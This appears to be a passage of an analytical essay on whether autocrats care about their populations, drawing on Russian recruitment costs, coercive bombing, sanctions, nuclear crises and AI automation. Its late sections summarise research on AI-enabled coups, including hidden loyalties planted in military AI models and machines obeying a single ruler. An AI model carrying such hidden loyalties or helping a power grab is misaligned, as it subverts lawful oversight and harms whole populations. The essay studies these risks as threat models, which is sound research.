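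Vladimir Putin has replaced most of these men by paying new recruits to enlist. In 2022, about half of Russia's regions offered volunteers a local bonus, which averaged 149,000 roubles. Meduza's *Russia's regions keep raising and slashing bonuses for signing up to fight* (2026) counts more than 350 increases since then. At the start of 2024 no region paid over a million roubles, and by the end of that year 40 did. The federal government adds 400,000. In the autumn of 2026 a recruit in St Petersburg could get up to 4.5 million roubles in all if he first took a job with a city enterprise such as the metro.

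The first three rows of the table come from *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026) by the economist Janis Kluge, who uses regional budgets to estimate recruitment. Haberler's *Rusya'nın petrol ve doğal gaz geliri kasımda yüzde 45 artışla* (2026), a Turkish news report on Russian finance ministry data, gives the 2026 oil and gas figure and its percentage change, which together imply the 2025 figure.

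| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract soldiers | 371,000 | 327,000 | −12% |
| Average regional bonus on 1 December (roubles) | 1.28 million | 1.68 million | +31% |
| Recruitment spending in 40-odd regions (roubles) | 220.8 billion | 283.0 billion | +28% |
| Federal oil and gas revenue (roubles) | about 8.0 trillion | 7.21 trillion | −10% |

Soldiers' bonuses rose by almost a third while oil revenue fell, which suggests that oil was not paying for them. They peaked in September, when oil and gas revenue for the year so far was down 17 percent. Oil and gas supply only a fifth of the state's budget income, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026), so Russia is not a rentier state by Beblawi's standard. Other federal receipts grew by 18.8 percent in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes'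 *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Fell 17.2% in January-September* (2026), so Putin was increasingly paying for his losses with taxes.

Oil still helped Russia pay for recruitment. Kluge expects recruitment to cost more than a trillion roubles in 2026, equal to about a seventh of the year's oil and gas revenue up to November. Russia had also saved oil money before the war, which made deficits easier to cover. Without oil, Russia might have had to choose sooner between conscripting men and ending the war, but we cannot tell when from figures for a single country.

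Several other things could explain the rising bonuses. Men may demand more money as they learn how many recruits die. The Kremlin gives the regions quotas, so they bid against each other for the same men. Recruiting agents have also driven up the cost. In Nizhny Tagil, officials paid them 400,000 roubles for each man who signed, and the local prosecutor complained that criminal groups that included police officers were trying to get the money.

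The cuts in bonuses are just as hard to interpret. Mordovia set its payment at 3 million roubles in August 2026 and cut it by mid-September, according to The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers* (2026). Kluge thinks that some regions are short of money and that others may have met their targets. Average payments also fell by nearly 5 percent in the two months after September's parliamentary elections. On 4 December the Defence Ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 roubles but withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026). The withdrawal at least suggests that officials disagreed about the cost.

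Putin pays heavily to make sure that the Russian soldiers who die have volunteered, which is evidence that he thinks their deaths can hurt him politically. If Russia signs up about 360,000 men in 2026, each will cost it at least 2.8 million roubles, or about $33,000. Putin could conscript them for far less, but when he tried a partial mobilization in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026) notes that he has so far refrained from another, although recruitment is falling. Money has let him choose to draw soldiers from families that are less likely to protest.

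Russia may not be able to replace its losses with paid recruits for much longer. Ukraine's military command counted more than 50,000 Russians killed or wounded in October 2026, according to Legalov's Radio Liberty report *Отрицательный рост* ("Negative Growth"). Only about 1,000 men a day were signing contracts, or roughly 30,000 a month. The real gap is probably smaller, because some of the wounded return to the front and Ukraine has reason to overstate Russian losses.

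The war is a much weaker test of how Putin would respond to a threat against Russian cities. Even the higher estimate of deaths is about one Russian in 200, spread over more than four years. McNamara's standard, killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying half of the country's industry, would mean at least forty times as many deaths, most of them within days. Putin could afford to replace the soldiers who died because Russia's factories were still working, its ports were still shipping oil and its other tax receipts were growing.

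## What bombing, sanctions and nuclear crises show about autocrats

The Russians who died in Ukraine were soldiers, and most had signed up for money. Other governments have tried to change a ruler's mind by harming his civilians, either by bombing their cities or by cutting off their trade. Most of these attempts were meant to make the ruler give something up, which the political scientist Robert Pape calls coercion in *Bombing to Win* (1996), whereas deterrence is meant to stop him from starting something. Pape thinks coercion is harder, because governments usually accept greater losses to keep territory than to take it. So a ruler who holds out under bombing might still have avoided the war if he had known how heavy the bombing would be.

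### Bombing civilians and bombing armies

Pape studied all 33 strategic air campaigns that he could identify between 1917 and 1991. He divided them into 40 cases, because circumstances changed during some of them. A campaign succeeded if the government under attack met the attacker's demands before its final defeat. An attacker can again use punishment or denial, and denial here means defeating the government's plan for holding or taking the disputed territory. Pape puts both into one formula:

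R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is what the government hopes to keep or win, and p(B) is its chance of doing so. C is the harm it expects from resisting, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The government gives in when R falls below zero. C has the same role here as D in deterrence.

Suppose a government values a province at 50, thinks it has an 80 percent chance of holding it, and is certain to suffer bombing whose harm it rates at 10. R is (0.8 × 50) − 10 = 30, so the government fights on. If the attacker doubles the bombing, R falls to 20 and the government still fights. But if the attacker destroys enough of the defending army to cut the chance of holding the province to 10 percent, R becomes 5 − 10 = −5, and the government gives in. A certain nuclear attack whose harm the government rates at 100 would lower R to −60 even if the army were undamaged.

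To test this, Pape rated how vulnerable civilians and armed forces were in each case. He rated civilian vulnerability as high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions, and very high if at least 5 percent were at risk. He rated military vulnerability as high if extra military effort could not assure control of the territory. The table combines his top two ratings and shows how often coercion succeeded. The right-hand column leaves out the four cases he classes as nuclear.

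| | All 40 cases | 36 conventional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians highly vulnerable | 8 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
| Civilians less vulnerable | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Military highly vulnerable | 14 of 17 | 12 of 15 |
| Military less vulnerable | 2 of 23 | 0 of 21 |

In the conventional cases, coercion succeeded a third of the time whether or not civilians were in great danger. No government gave in to conventional attack while it still had a good chance of holding its ground. For example, according to Pape in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), American bombing of North Vietnam killed fewer civilians in 1972 than between 1965 and 1968, but only the 1972 campaign won concessions. By then Hanoi had switched from guerrilla war to a large conventional invasion, and bombers could attack its supply lines.

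Critics have often found Pape's categories too mechanistic, according to War on the Rocks. His result for denial is also partly circular, because he rates military vulnerability as very high when a government is almost certain to lose the disputed territory, and a government in that position gives up little by conceding it. The circularity doesn't affect his finding about civilians, but that finding rests on only twelve conventional cases in which civilians were highly vulnerable.

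Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) tested the argument on a larger set of cases, from 1917 to 1999. It found 19 successes in 53 attempts, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Its statistical model estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Greater military vulnerability made success more likely, but greater civilian vulnerability had no effect, and neither did whether the target was a democracy or an autocracy.

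That last result fits poorly with selectorate theory. If leaders with large coalitions mind civilian deaths more, one might expect them to concede more readily when bombed. But a democratic public may also want to fight on, as the British did in 1940, and a leader who needs its votes then has good reason to resist. A closer test would be whether the same number of deaths makes democratic leaders more likely to concede than autocrats, but few campaigns have been heavy enough for that. Even Pape's "very high" rating starts at 5 percent of the population, far below McNamara's standard.

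Horowitz and Reiter also found that coercion succeeded less often when the attacker demanded a change of leader. Unlike giving up a province, this would remove the ruler from power and might lead to his death. Germany in 1945 is one of only three cases that Pape's theory got wrong. The theory predicted that Adolf Hitler would surrender, because Germany's civilians and army were both extremely vulnerable. But the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, which would have ended his rule and probably his life, and he fought until Soviet troops were a few streets away.

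Japan's leaders also held out under terrible losses. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, and the government fought on for five more months. On 10 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria, it offered to surrender but still bargained over the regime. Its one condition was that the emperor keep his powers as sovereign.

### Why Milosevic gave up Kosovo

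NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province with a mostly Albanian population. Pape calls this the one case in a hundred years in which punishing civilians may have worked. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, examines why Milosevic refused NATO's terms in March but accepted them on 3 June.

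Hosmer's main judgment is that Milosevic weighed every option almost entirely by how it would affect his hold on power. Hosmer worked from public statements, interviews, opinion polls and news reports. He had no records of Milosevic's private deliberations, and he calls any conclusions about Milosevic's motives "somewhat speculative".

In March, accepting the agreement on offer seemed more dangerous to Milosevic than refusing it. He had built his career on Serb control of Kosovo, and the agreement might have led to a vote on the province's independence. Serbs rallied behind him when the bombing began, but after about a month they grew tired of air-raid alerts and afraid for their families, and opposition politicians called for a settlement. By June he could make concessions that might have removed him from office if he had made them before the war.

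Refusing NATO's terms had also become more dangerous. Belgrade was receiving about 6 percent of its normal electricity, and most of the city had no running water because the pumps had stopped. One local economist estimated that air attacks had put 600,000 people out of work. About three-quarters of the country's homes needed electricity for heating, either for heaters or to pump hot water from a central plant, and winter was only months away. Milosevic and his colleagues believed that NATO would destroy the remaining bridges, power stations and factories if they refused.

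NATO's bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, by Pape's count, or fewer than one person in 10,000. Milosevic seems to have feared what millions of cold, unemployed survivors might do, rather than the deaths. He said that refusing NATO's terms would have led to a great many deaths, but he had just lost a province and had an obvious reason to explain giving in that way. We can't infer from his fear of angry survivors how he would have felt about an attack that killed most of the population.

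Pape thinks the threat of invasion explains the settlement better. NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening roads in Albania. He quotes the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who warned on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. But Milosevic had accepted the terms five days earlier, though the generals were still negotiating the withdrawal. NATO commanders thought an invasion would need at least 150,000 troops, and Western officials expected assembling them to take two or three months. Hosmer treats invasion as a real but lesser worry, which fits the timing better.

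The army's losses don't explain the settlement well either, because most of the Serb tanks, artillery and troops in Kosovo had dispersed and hidden, and survived. Hosmer's sponsor had an interest in hearing that air power was decisive, and Pape had a theory to defend, but Hosmer gives little credit to the strikes on military targets that used most of NATO's weapons.

### Bombing a ruler's friends

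NATO and European governments also put pressure on the people Milosevic depended on. On 21 April cruise missiles hit a 23-storey building in Belgrade that held the offices of his party and his wife's party, and television stations owned by his relatives and associates. *Newsweek* reported that Americans phoned or faxed factory owners close to him to warn that their plants would be bombed within 24 hours. European governments banned about 360 of his associates from entering or doing business in their countries.

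Writers on the war disagree about how much this mattered. According to *Strongmen Cry Too*, Gray and Lambeth think Milosevic yielded largely because NATO was harming the small group that kept him in power. Hosmer thinks the owners wanted the bombing to stop, and cites reports that Milosevic's closest associates were pressing him to settle, but puts more weight on the damage to the wider economy.

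*Strongmen Cry Too* objects that no key member of the regime deserted Milosevic. He compensated his associates for their losses with shares in a state-run trade in smuggled heroin, cigarettes and petrol. This shows how cheaply a ruler can compensate a small coalition, as selectorate theory predicts. But the lack of defections is weak evidence that his associates put no pressure on him, because a factory owner who urged him in May to settle had no need to desert him after he settled in June.

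To test whether the bombing hurt Milosevic with voters, the same study compares how support for his party changed in the municipalities NATO hit and in those it spared, using local elections from 1992, 1996 and 2000. NATO hit 108 of Serbia's 160 municipalities outside Kosovo. The bombing reduced his party's share of the vote by an estimated 2.6 percentage points and that of its nationalist coalition partner by 3.8 points. Turnout did not change. The full political damage may have been larger, because power cuts and inflation also affected places that no bomb had hit.

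Milosevic lost the presidential election of September 2000. According to a *Washington Post* analysis that Hosmer quotes, he then expected the police and the army to crush the protesters, but they didn't. Ordinary Serbs could thus vote him out or fill the streets before the police stopped them, and North Koreans can do neither. His settlement over Kosovo is fairly good evidence that hardship can move an autocrat who has to win elections, but much weaker evidence about one who doesn't.

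### Sanctions and lost rents

A government under blockade can often choose who goes hungry. Pape notes that Germany starved Poland and the occupied parts of the Soviet Union during the Second World War while sustaining its own war effort. A ruler under economic sanctions has the same choice, so sanctions can reduce his income without much harm to his supporters, or impoverish the public and leave his income intact.

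Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright's *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) examined whether sanctions made autocrats more likely to lose office between 1960 and 1997. Sanctions raised that risk, including the risk of a coup, in personalist regimes, where one man controls appointments and policy. They had little effect in single-party and military regimes.

Their explanation is that personalist dictators tend to pay for loyalty with rents from abroad, such as aid and export revenue, and sanctions take much of that money away. Parties and juntas are better at raising taxes and shifting spending, and they have other ways to hold their supporters together. Personalist rulers under pressure typically cut spending on areas such as public jobs and investment, which passes part of the loss to the public.

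Sanctions can also make a rival more attractive. In the selectorate model example, the ruler collects 50 a year and could keep her 10 supporters loyal for about 2.5 each. If sanctions halve her revenue, she can pay them at most 2.5 each, even if she keeps nothing. A challenger who expects foreign governments to lift the sanctions once she is gone can promise the full 5. With 1,000 people in the selectorate, she would need to pay each supporter slightly more than 2.5 to match him, which is just more than she has.

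A nuclear strike would give a challenger no advantage over the ruler, because he would inherit the same ruins. Until it is carried out, a threat of nuclear retaliation works more like sanctions, because the ruler's supporters can still save what they own by replacing him.

### Iraq under embargo

Sanctions did not bring down Saddam Hussein, even though his personalist regime depended on oil and should have been vulnerable to them. The United Nations banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after he invaded Kuwait. The economy collapsed and professionals sold their belongings to buy food, but he stayed in power until American and British troops invaded in 2003.

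The embargo weakened Saddam Hussein less than it weakened most Iraqis. From September 1990 his government distributed food rations to almost every household, which kept people alive and made them depend on the state. He rejected a UN offer in 1991 to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil for food and medicine, and accepted a similar arrangement only in 1996. John and Karl Mueller observed in 1999 that Iraq's leaders sometimes seemed more interested in maximizing their country's suffering than in relieving it. He also sold oil illegally through neighbouring countries and took kickbacks from companies. American investigators later estimated that he made about $11 billion illicitly between 1990 and 2003, which he could spend on the people who protected him.

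The best-known evidence of mass death under the embargo on Iraq turned out to be false. A 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, found that child mortality in most of the country had more than doubled, and many people concluded that about 500,000 children had died as a result. Several surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier figures. The episode suggests that Saddam was glad for the world to believe in the deaths, because that belief strengthened the case for lifting the embargo, but it does not show that a dictator can calmly accept the deaths of half a million children.

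Hardship alone didn't bring Saddam Hussein down, although he had good reason to fear his people. In March 1991, after his defeat in Kuwait, rebels took control of most of Iraq's provinces. He crushed them with loyal army units and killed tens of thousands of people. American officials said repeatedly that sanctions would remain as long as he did, so he had little to gain by conceding. This fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding that coercion works less well when the attacker wants the leader gone.

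### The nuclear record

Pape thinks nuclear threats work differently, because they can put more people at risk than any government could bear to lose. Coercion succeeded in all four of his nuclear cases, but other causes could explain much of that success. He argues that American nuclear threats made China accept the last terms of the Korean armistice in June 1953. But Moscow had already decided in March, two weeks after Stalin's death, to end the war, and Washington gave its best-known warning to India only in May. Soviet threats may have helped push Britain and France out of Suez in 1956, but a run on the pound, which the United States refused to stop, also helped.

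Successful deterrence is even harder to identify, because nobody can be sure that an attack would otherwise have come. A nuclear strike would also usually threaten the people, the regime and the ruler together, so it is hard to tell which loss a ruler feared most. The best evidence is what he said in private and what he tried to protect.

**The Soviet Union, 1962.** Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba and withdrew them after President Kennedy blockaded the island. Far more American nuclear weapons could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet ones could reach the United States. On 22 October, according to meeting notes, Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that he had not meant to start a war and that, tragically, the crisis might end in a big one. Four days later he wrote to Kennedy that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ended only after rolling through cities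 and villages. When Fidel Castro urged him to strike first if the Americans invaded Cuba, he replied that this would have started a thermonuclear world war.

Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy and Castro were partly tactical, but the notes of the private meeting also record fear of war. They don't record whether he feared more for the Soviet people or for Soviet power. The retreat humiliated him, and his colleagues held it against him when they removed him in 1964. He had accepted a sure loss of standing to avoid a possible war. That fits concern for the country better than a simple wish to keep his job, though a war could also have cost him his job and his life. Kennedy made the retreat easier by promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

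In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island. That summer, Soviet officials signaled that they were considering an attack on China's nuclear installations, and one asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. China had a few nuclear weapons but little ability to deliver them. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Mao Zedong did not take the threat seriously at first, and that it led him to negotiate once he did.

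In October China agreed to talks, but its leaders then began to suspect that the Soviet delegation's arrival would be cover for a surprise attack. Mao went to Wuhan and his deputy, Lin Biao, to Suzhou, while Zhou Enlai stayed behind to run the government. Lin put the armed forces on alert. Mao had spoken calmly in Moscow twelve years earlier about the deaths of half of humanity, but the possibility of a Soviet bomb falling on Beijing worried him.

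Fear for the leadership and the nuclear programme fits these events best. The Soviet hints mostly concerned installations, and the leaders took great care to leave the capital. But any government that expects an attack would normally move its leaders, and ordinary people in Beijing and other cities were digging shelters for themselves. Mao's safety can't be the whole explanation, because he had agreed to the talks before he left. He also conceded very little, since China gave up none of its border claims.

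**Iraq, 1991.** Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, but he didn't use them against the coalition that drove him out of Kuwait. In a letter that January, President George H. W. Bush warned him of terrible consequences if he used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would try to eliminate the regime. Bush had privately decided against responding with nuclear weapons, but Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might.

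Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, told UN inspectors in 1995 that fear of nuclear retaliation had kept Iraq from using these weapons. A former head of military intelligence said much the same. Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that Iraq had not used them because its sovereignty had not been in danger. These accounts are compatible, because Saddam might have thought the weapons worth using only if he was about to lose everything. UN inspectors learned that Iraq had prepared missiles with chemical and biological warheads to launch if an enemy attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons.

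Fear for his regime is the most plausible reason Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. He had gassed thousands of his own citizens at Halabja three years earlier, so he was unlikely to hold back mainly for the sake of civilians. But his ministries, his family and most of his supporters were also in Baghdad, and a nuclear strike there would have destroyed nearly everything he valued. He may also have thought that gas would do little harm to soldiers with masks and protective suits. Bush had also warned him not to destroy Kuwait's oil wells, and he set fire to them anyway, which suggests that he took some parts of the warning more seriously than others.

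If Baker's threat worked, it was partly because the coalition had not already promised to remove Saddam. An essay published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that an autocrat's choices in a limited nuclear war would depend mainly on whether he thought his rule was in danger. If he did, he would have reason to escalate, but if he felt completely secure, he might stop fearing American retaliation. The essay doesn't test its assumption about what autocrats want, but its argument fits Iraq in 1991 well.

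### Personal dictators with nuclear weapons

In *Armed and Dangerous* (2018), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan worries about personalist dictators such as Kim Jong Un having nuclear weapons. As in Weeks's work on conventional conflicts, few people around such a ruler can stop him, and few dare to bring him bad news.

Bad advice can stop a threat from deterring even a ruler who cares about his cities as much as any other ruler does. In the baseline example, D is 30 and G is 20. If the true chance of retaliation is 0.9, the expected loss is 27, and a well-informed ruler holds back. But if frightened aides tell a ruler that the chance is only 0.2, he expects to lose 6 and attacks.

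Stalin and Mao were also personal dictators, and neither used nuclear weapons. That is some reassurance, but they are only two cases, and neither man faced defeat after acquiring a nuclear arsenal. A dictator who expects to lose his office and his life soon to rebels or an invading army has little more to lose personally from retaliation. Any remaining restraint has to come from concern for the people he leaves behind, or from subordinates who refuse his orders.

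Hitler had no such concern at the end of the war. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power plants. When his armaments minister, Albert Speer, objected that the German people would need them to survive, Hitler reportedly said that a people who had lost the war did not deserve to survive. Speer and many local officials quietly disobeyed the order.

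## How AI could end a ruler's need for the population

Officials could obstruct Hitler's demolition order because he needed them to carry it out. Every ruler so far has depended on people to obey orders, pay taxes and run power stations. If machines could replace people in all these roles, a ruler might no longer need most of the population. But that wouldn't settle whether he would mind losing it any less, however capable the machines were.

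### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil, because both take enormous capital to develop and can then bring in money without much work by ordinary people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, that spending would bring no financial return. Drago and Laine call the resulting neglect the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals.

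They expect AI to tempt rulers more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to pump the oil and guard the wells, and it has to plan for the day the oil runs out. AI could run the wells, the ministries and the army, and it keeps improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money to see whether the curse has begun. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A rising corporate share would show that a government could fund itself while neglecting its people, but not that it would neglect them, since Norway relies on oil and still looks after its people.

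Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a greedy ruler. They argue that governments serve people partly because voters make them and partly because they need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook, since no government has ever done without people. Competition between states pushes officials to automate, because a country that keeps humans in its army or ministries may fall behind one that replaces them. Each step may look sensible, and may even reduce corruption or crime, but people lose their leverage over the state without anyone deciding to take it away.

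In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, the state treats them as a nuisance and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms. Even if people were comfortable, threats against them could fail to deter their ruler. If machines made a country very rich, its ruler could feed and house everyone for a small part of his income, so doing this would be little evidence that he would give up much more to save them.

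Both works are about how governments treat their citizens in peacetime, and neither covers nuclear threats. A ruler who would close a school because it is no longer worth funding might still not accept the deaths of its pupils.

### Replacing taxpayers, workers and soldiers

Revenue is the easiest thing to replace in principle, because a treasury only needs somebody's profits to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

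maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, for illustration, the ceiling falls as follows.

| Labour's share of income | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 4.8% |

The US federal government collects about 17 percent of GDP. If it could tax income from work at about 85 percent, which workers would strongly oppose, it could raise that much from work alone until labour's share of income fell to about a fifth. Automation would therefore have to be extensive before a government could no longer fund itself by taxing workers. But a government could stop needing them sooner if machines generated enough revenue from other sources.

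Governments could also tax what people buy. Irwin and colleagues favour this for an economy in which people do little of the work but still consume most of what machines produce. A ruler in that economy would need people as shoppers less than it might seem. If the shoppers live on state benefits, a sales tax only returns the government's own money. If they live on shares in AI companies, their heirs or the treasury can collect the dividends after they die, whereas a worker's earning power is lost at death.

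Replacing workers is harder, because machines would have to do physical work and repair one another. AI can plan the maintenance of a power station, but a person still has to replace a valve. Drago and Laine think robotics lags well behind software and will limit how fast AI transforms the physical economy.

Administration is closest to what AI already does well, since officials mostly read, write, calculate and apply rules. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Tax collection might need even fewer people. Most states rely on millions of people to declare their income more or less honestly, but a treasury that got its revenue from a dozen AI companies would need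 only a few auditors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials also use discretion, so replacing them would remove many small chances to soften a harsh rule.

To replace soldiers, machines would have to hold ground as well as destroy things. In the past, the weapons available affected how many people a ruler needed. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues, who argue that in the ancient world, scarce bronze weapons gave power to small chariot-riding elites. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Armed drones could reverse that change if a few people could own and direct large numbers of them.

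How many soldiers a ruler needs also depends on the kind of war he has in mind. A few hundred people can launch a country's nuclear missiles, but taking and policing a neighbour's province requires an army.

Policing includes watching people and arresting them, and AI is much closer to doing the watching. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for a population of 16 million. A few computer systems could now read a whole country's messages and pick out the likely troublemakers, but people or robots would still have to arrest them.

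Human police and soldiers also give a ruler a reason to protect the cities, because their families live there. Kulveit and colleagues note that these forces may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits them. Armed machines have no families, so a ruler who replaced human forces with them would no longer have this reason to protect the cities.

### Forces that cannot refuse orders

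A ruler has to allow for the possibility that his forces will refuse to act against the population, though refusal does not always work. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison for five years, and other commanders obeyed. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

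Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on rulers. People have always needed others to cooperate in order to seize power and to keep it as dictators. A head of state who could replace reluctant officers and officials with AI systems would no longer have to persuade them. He might openly order the armed forces to deploy machines that obeyed him personally. Or someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later bought. A small group with far better AI than anyone else might also use it to plan a coup and break into military networks.

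Proposed safeguards include government rules that forbid military AI to be loyal to one person and require it to refuse illegal orders. Such an AI could be a better safeguard than a military officer, who might obey an illegal order out of fear for their family. But the people who control the AI's software could change that rule, so the safeguard works only as long as no single person controls the software.

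A ruler could protect himself from his own supporters without automating the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Machines that reliably obeyed him could therefore provide this protection long before AI could run an economy. He would still need taxpayers and workers, but if he wanted to start a war, his generals could no longer stop him by threatening to desert.

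This weakens the restraint that Jessica Weeks found in some autocracies. In the selectorate example, a ruler had to compensate her 10 supporters for the risk of a dangerous war. If machines guard her, she can dismiss the supporters.

A ruler who relied on machines would probably still depend on the engineers who maintain them and install new software. Anyone who can change the machines' instructions can turn them against her. She could keep the passwords herself, but few rulers could tell whether an engineer had tampered with an update. Her winning coalition might then consist of a dozen technicians instead of a few hundred officers. She might also fear that the machines would disobey her, since methods for making AI reliably obedient are still imperfect.

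### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The US government still depends mainly on people for its revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied 49 percent of federal revenue, payroll taxes 35 percent and corporate taxes 11 percent. Taxes on work supplied somewhat less than the combined 84 percent from income and payroll taxes, because part of the individual income tax falls on investments and business profits. Britain got a little over two-fifths of its receipts in 2024–25 from income tax and National Insurance, its payroll tax.

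China's main government budget relies much more on value-added tax and corporate income tax than on personal income tax, which brought in about 1.45 trillion yuan in 2024, under 7 percent of the budget. Workers and employers also pay large social insurance contributions, which China accounts for separately. In Russia, most personal income tax goes to the regions, not to the federal government.

These shares understate how much Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin needs workers today. If half of China's workers died, its factories would sell and earn less, so taxes on sales and profits would fall too. But a government that already taxes companies could switch to taxing AI income fairly easily. If machines took over the factories, China could collect many of the same taxes from the same firms, while the United States would have to rebuild its tax system.

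American workers' share of income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

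Most of that decline came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts labour's share of business income outside farming at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation, workers' weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income. These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the share has barely moved in a century, though they used a different measure. A government can therefore remain thoroughly dependent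 on its workers while their share of income falls by more than ten points.

As of June 2026, AI's effect on jobs was still small and mostly limited to young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers through payroll records and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This was mainly because employers were hiring fewer young workers, not because they were dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does people's tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where it mostly helps people do their tasks.

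Drago and Laine had predicted much of this in April 2025. They expected companies to stop hiring beginners first, then lay off junior staff, and only later replace managers. The payroll data fit the start of that sequence but can't confirm the rest. The gap shrinks when the payroll researchers allow for education, and some of it began before generative AI, so they call their findings early indicators, not proof of cause.

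Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer may take a job in sales.

European evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that firms using AI heavily employ about as many people as other firms. Germany's ifo Institute found in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that employment of people starting their careers was falling in exposed occupations while total employment stayed stable. No government has yet lost much of its need for workers.

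Robots were further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2024. More than two million of them were in China, which has over 700 million workers. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a factory arranged around them. Machines that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen or a damaged substation are much rarer.

Armies have automated killing faster than holding ground. In Ukraine, drones inflict a large share of casualties, and some steer themselves over the last few hundred metres when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured its defenders using only drones and ground robots. But people still planned that attack and operated the machines, and it was unusual enough to make the news.

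Russia's rising bonuses for recruits are evidence of how much armies still need men. Putin would hardly have raised them if drones could have done the infantry's work.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when machines could do nearly all work range from a few years away to most of a century away. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems that improve themselves in 2027 and then quickly develop general-purpose robots. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

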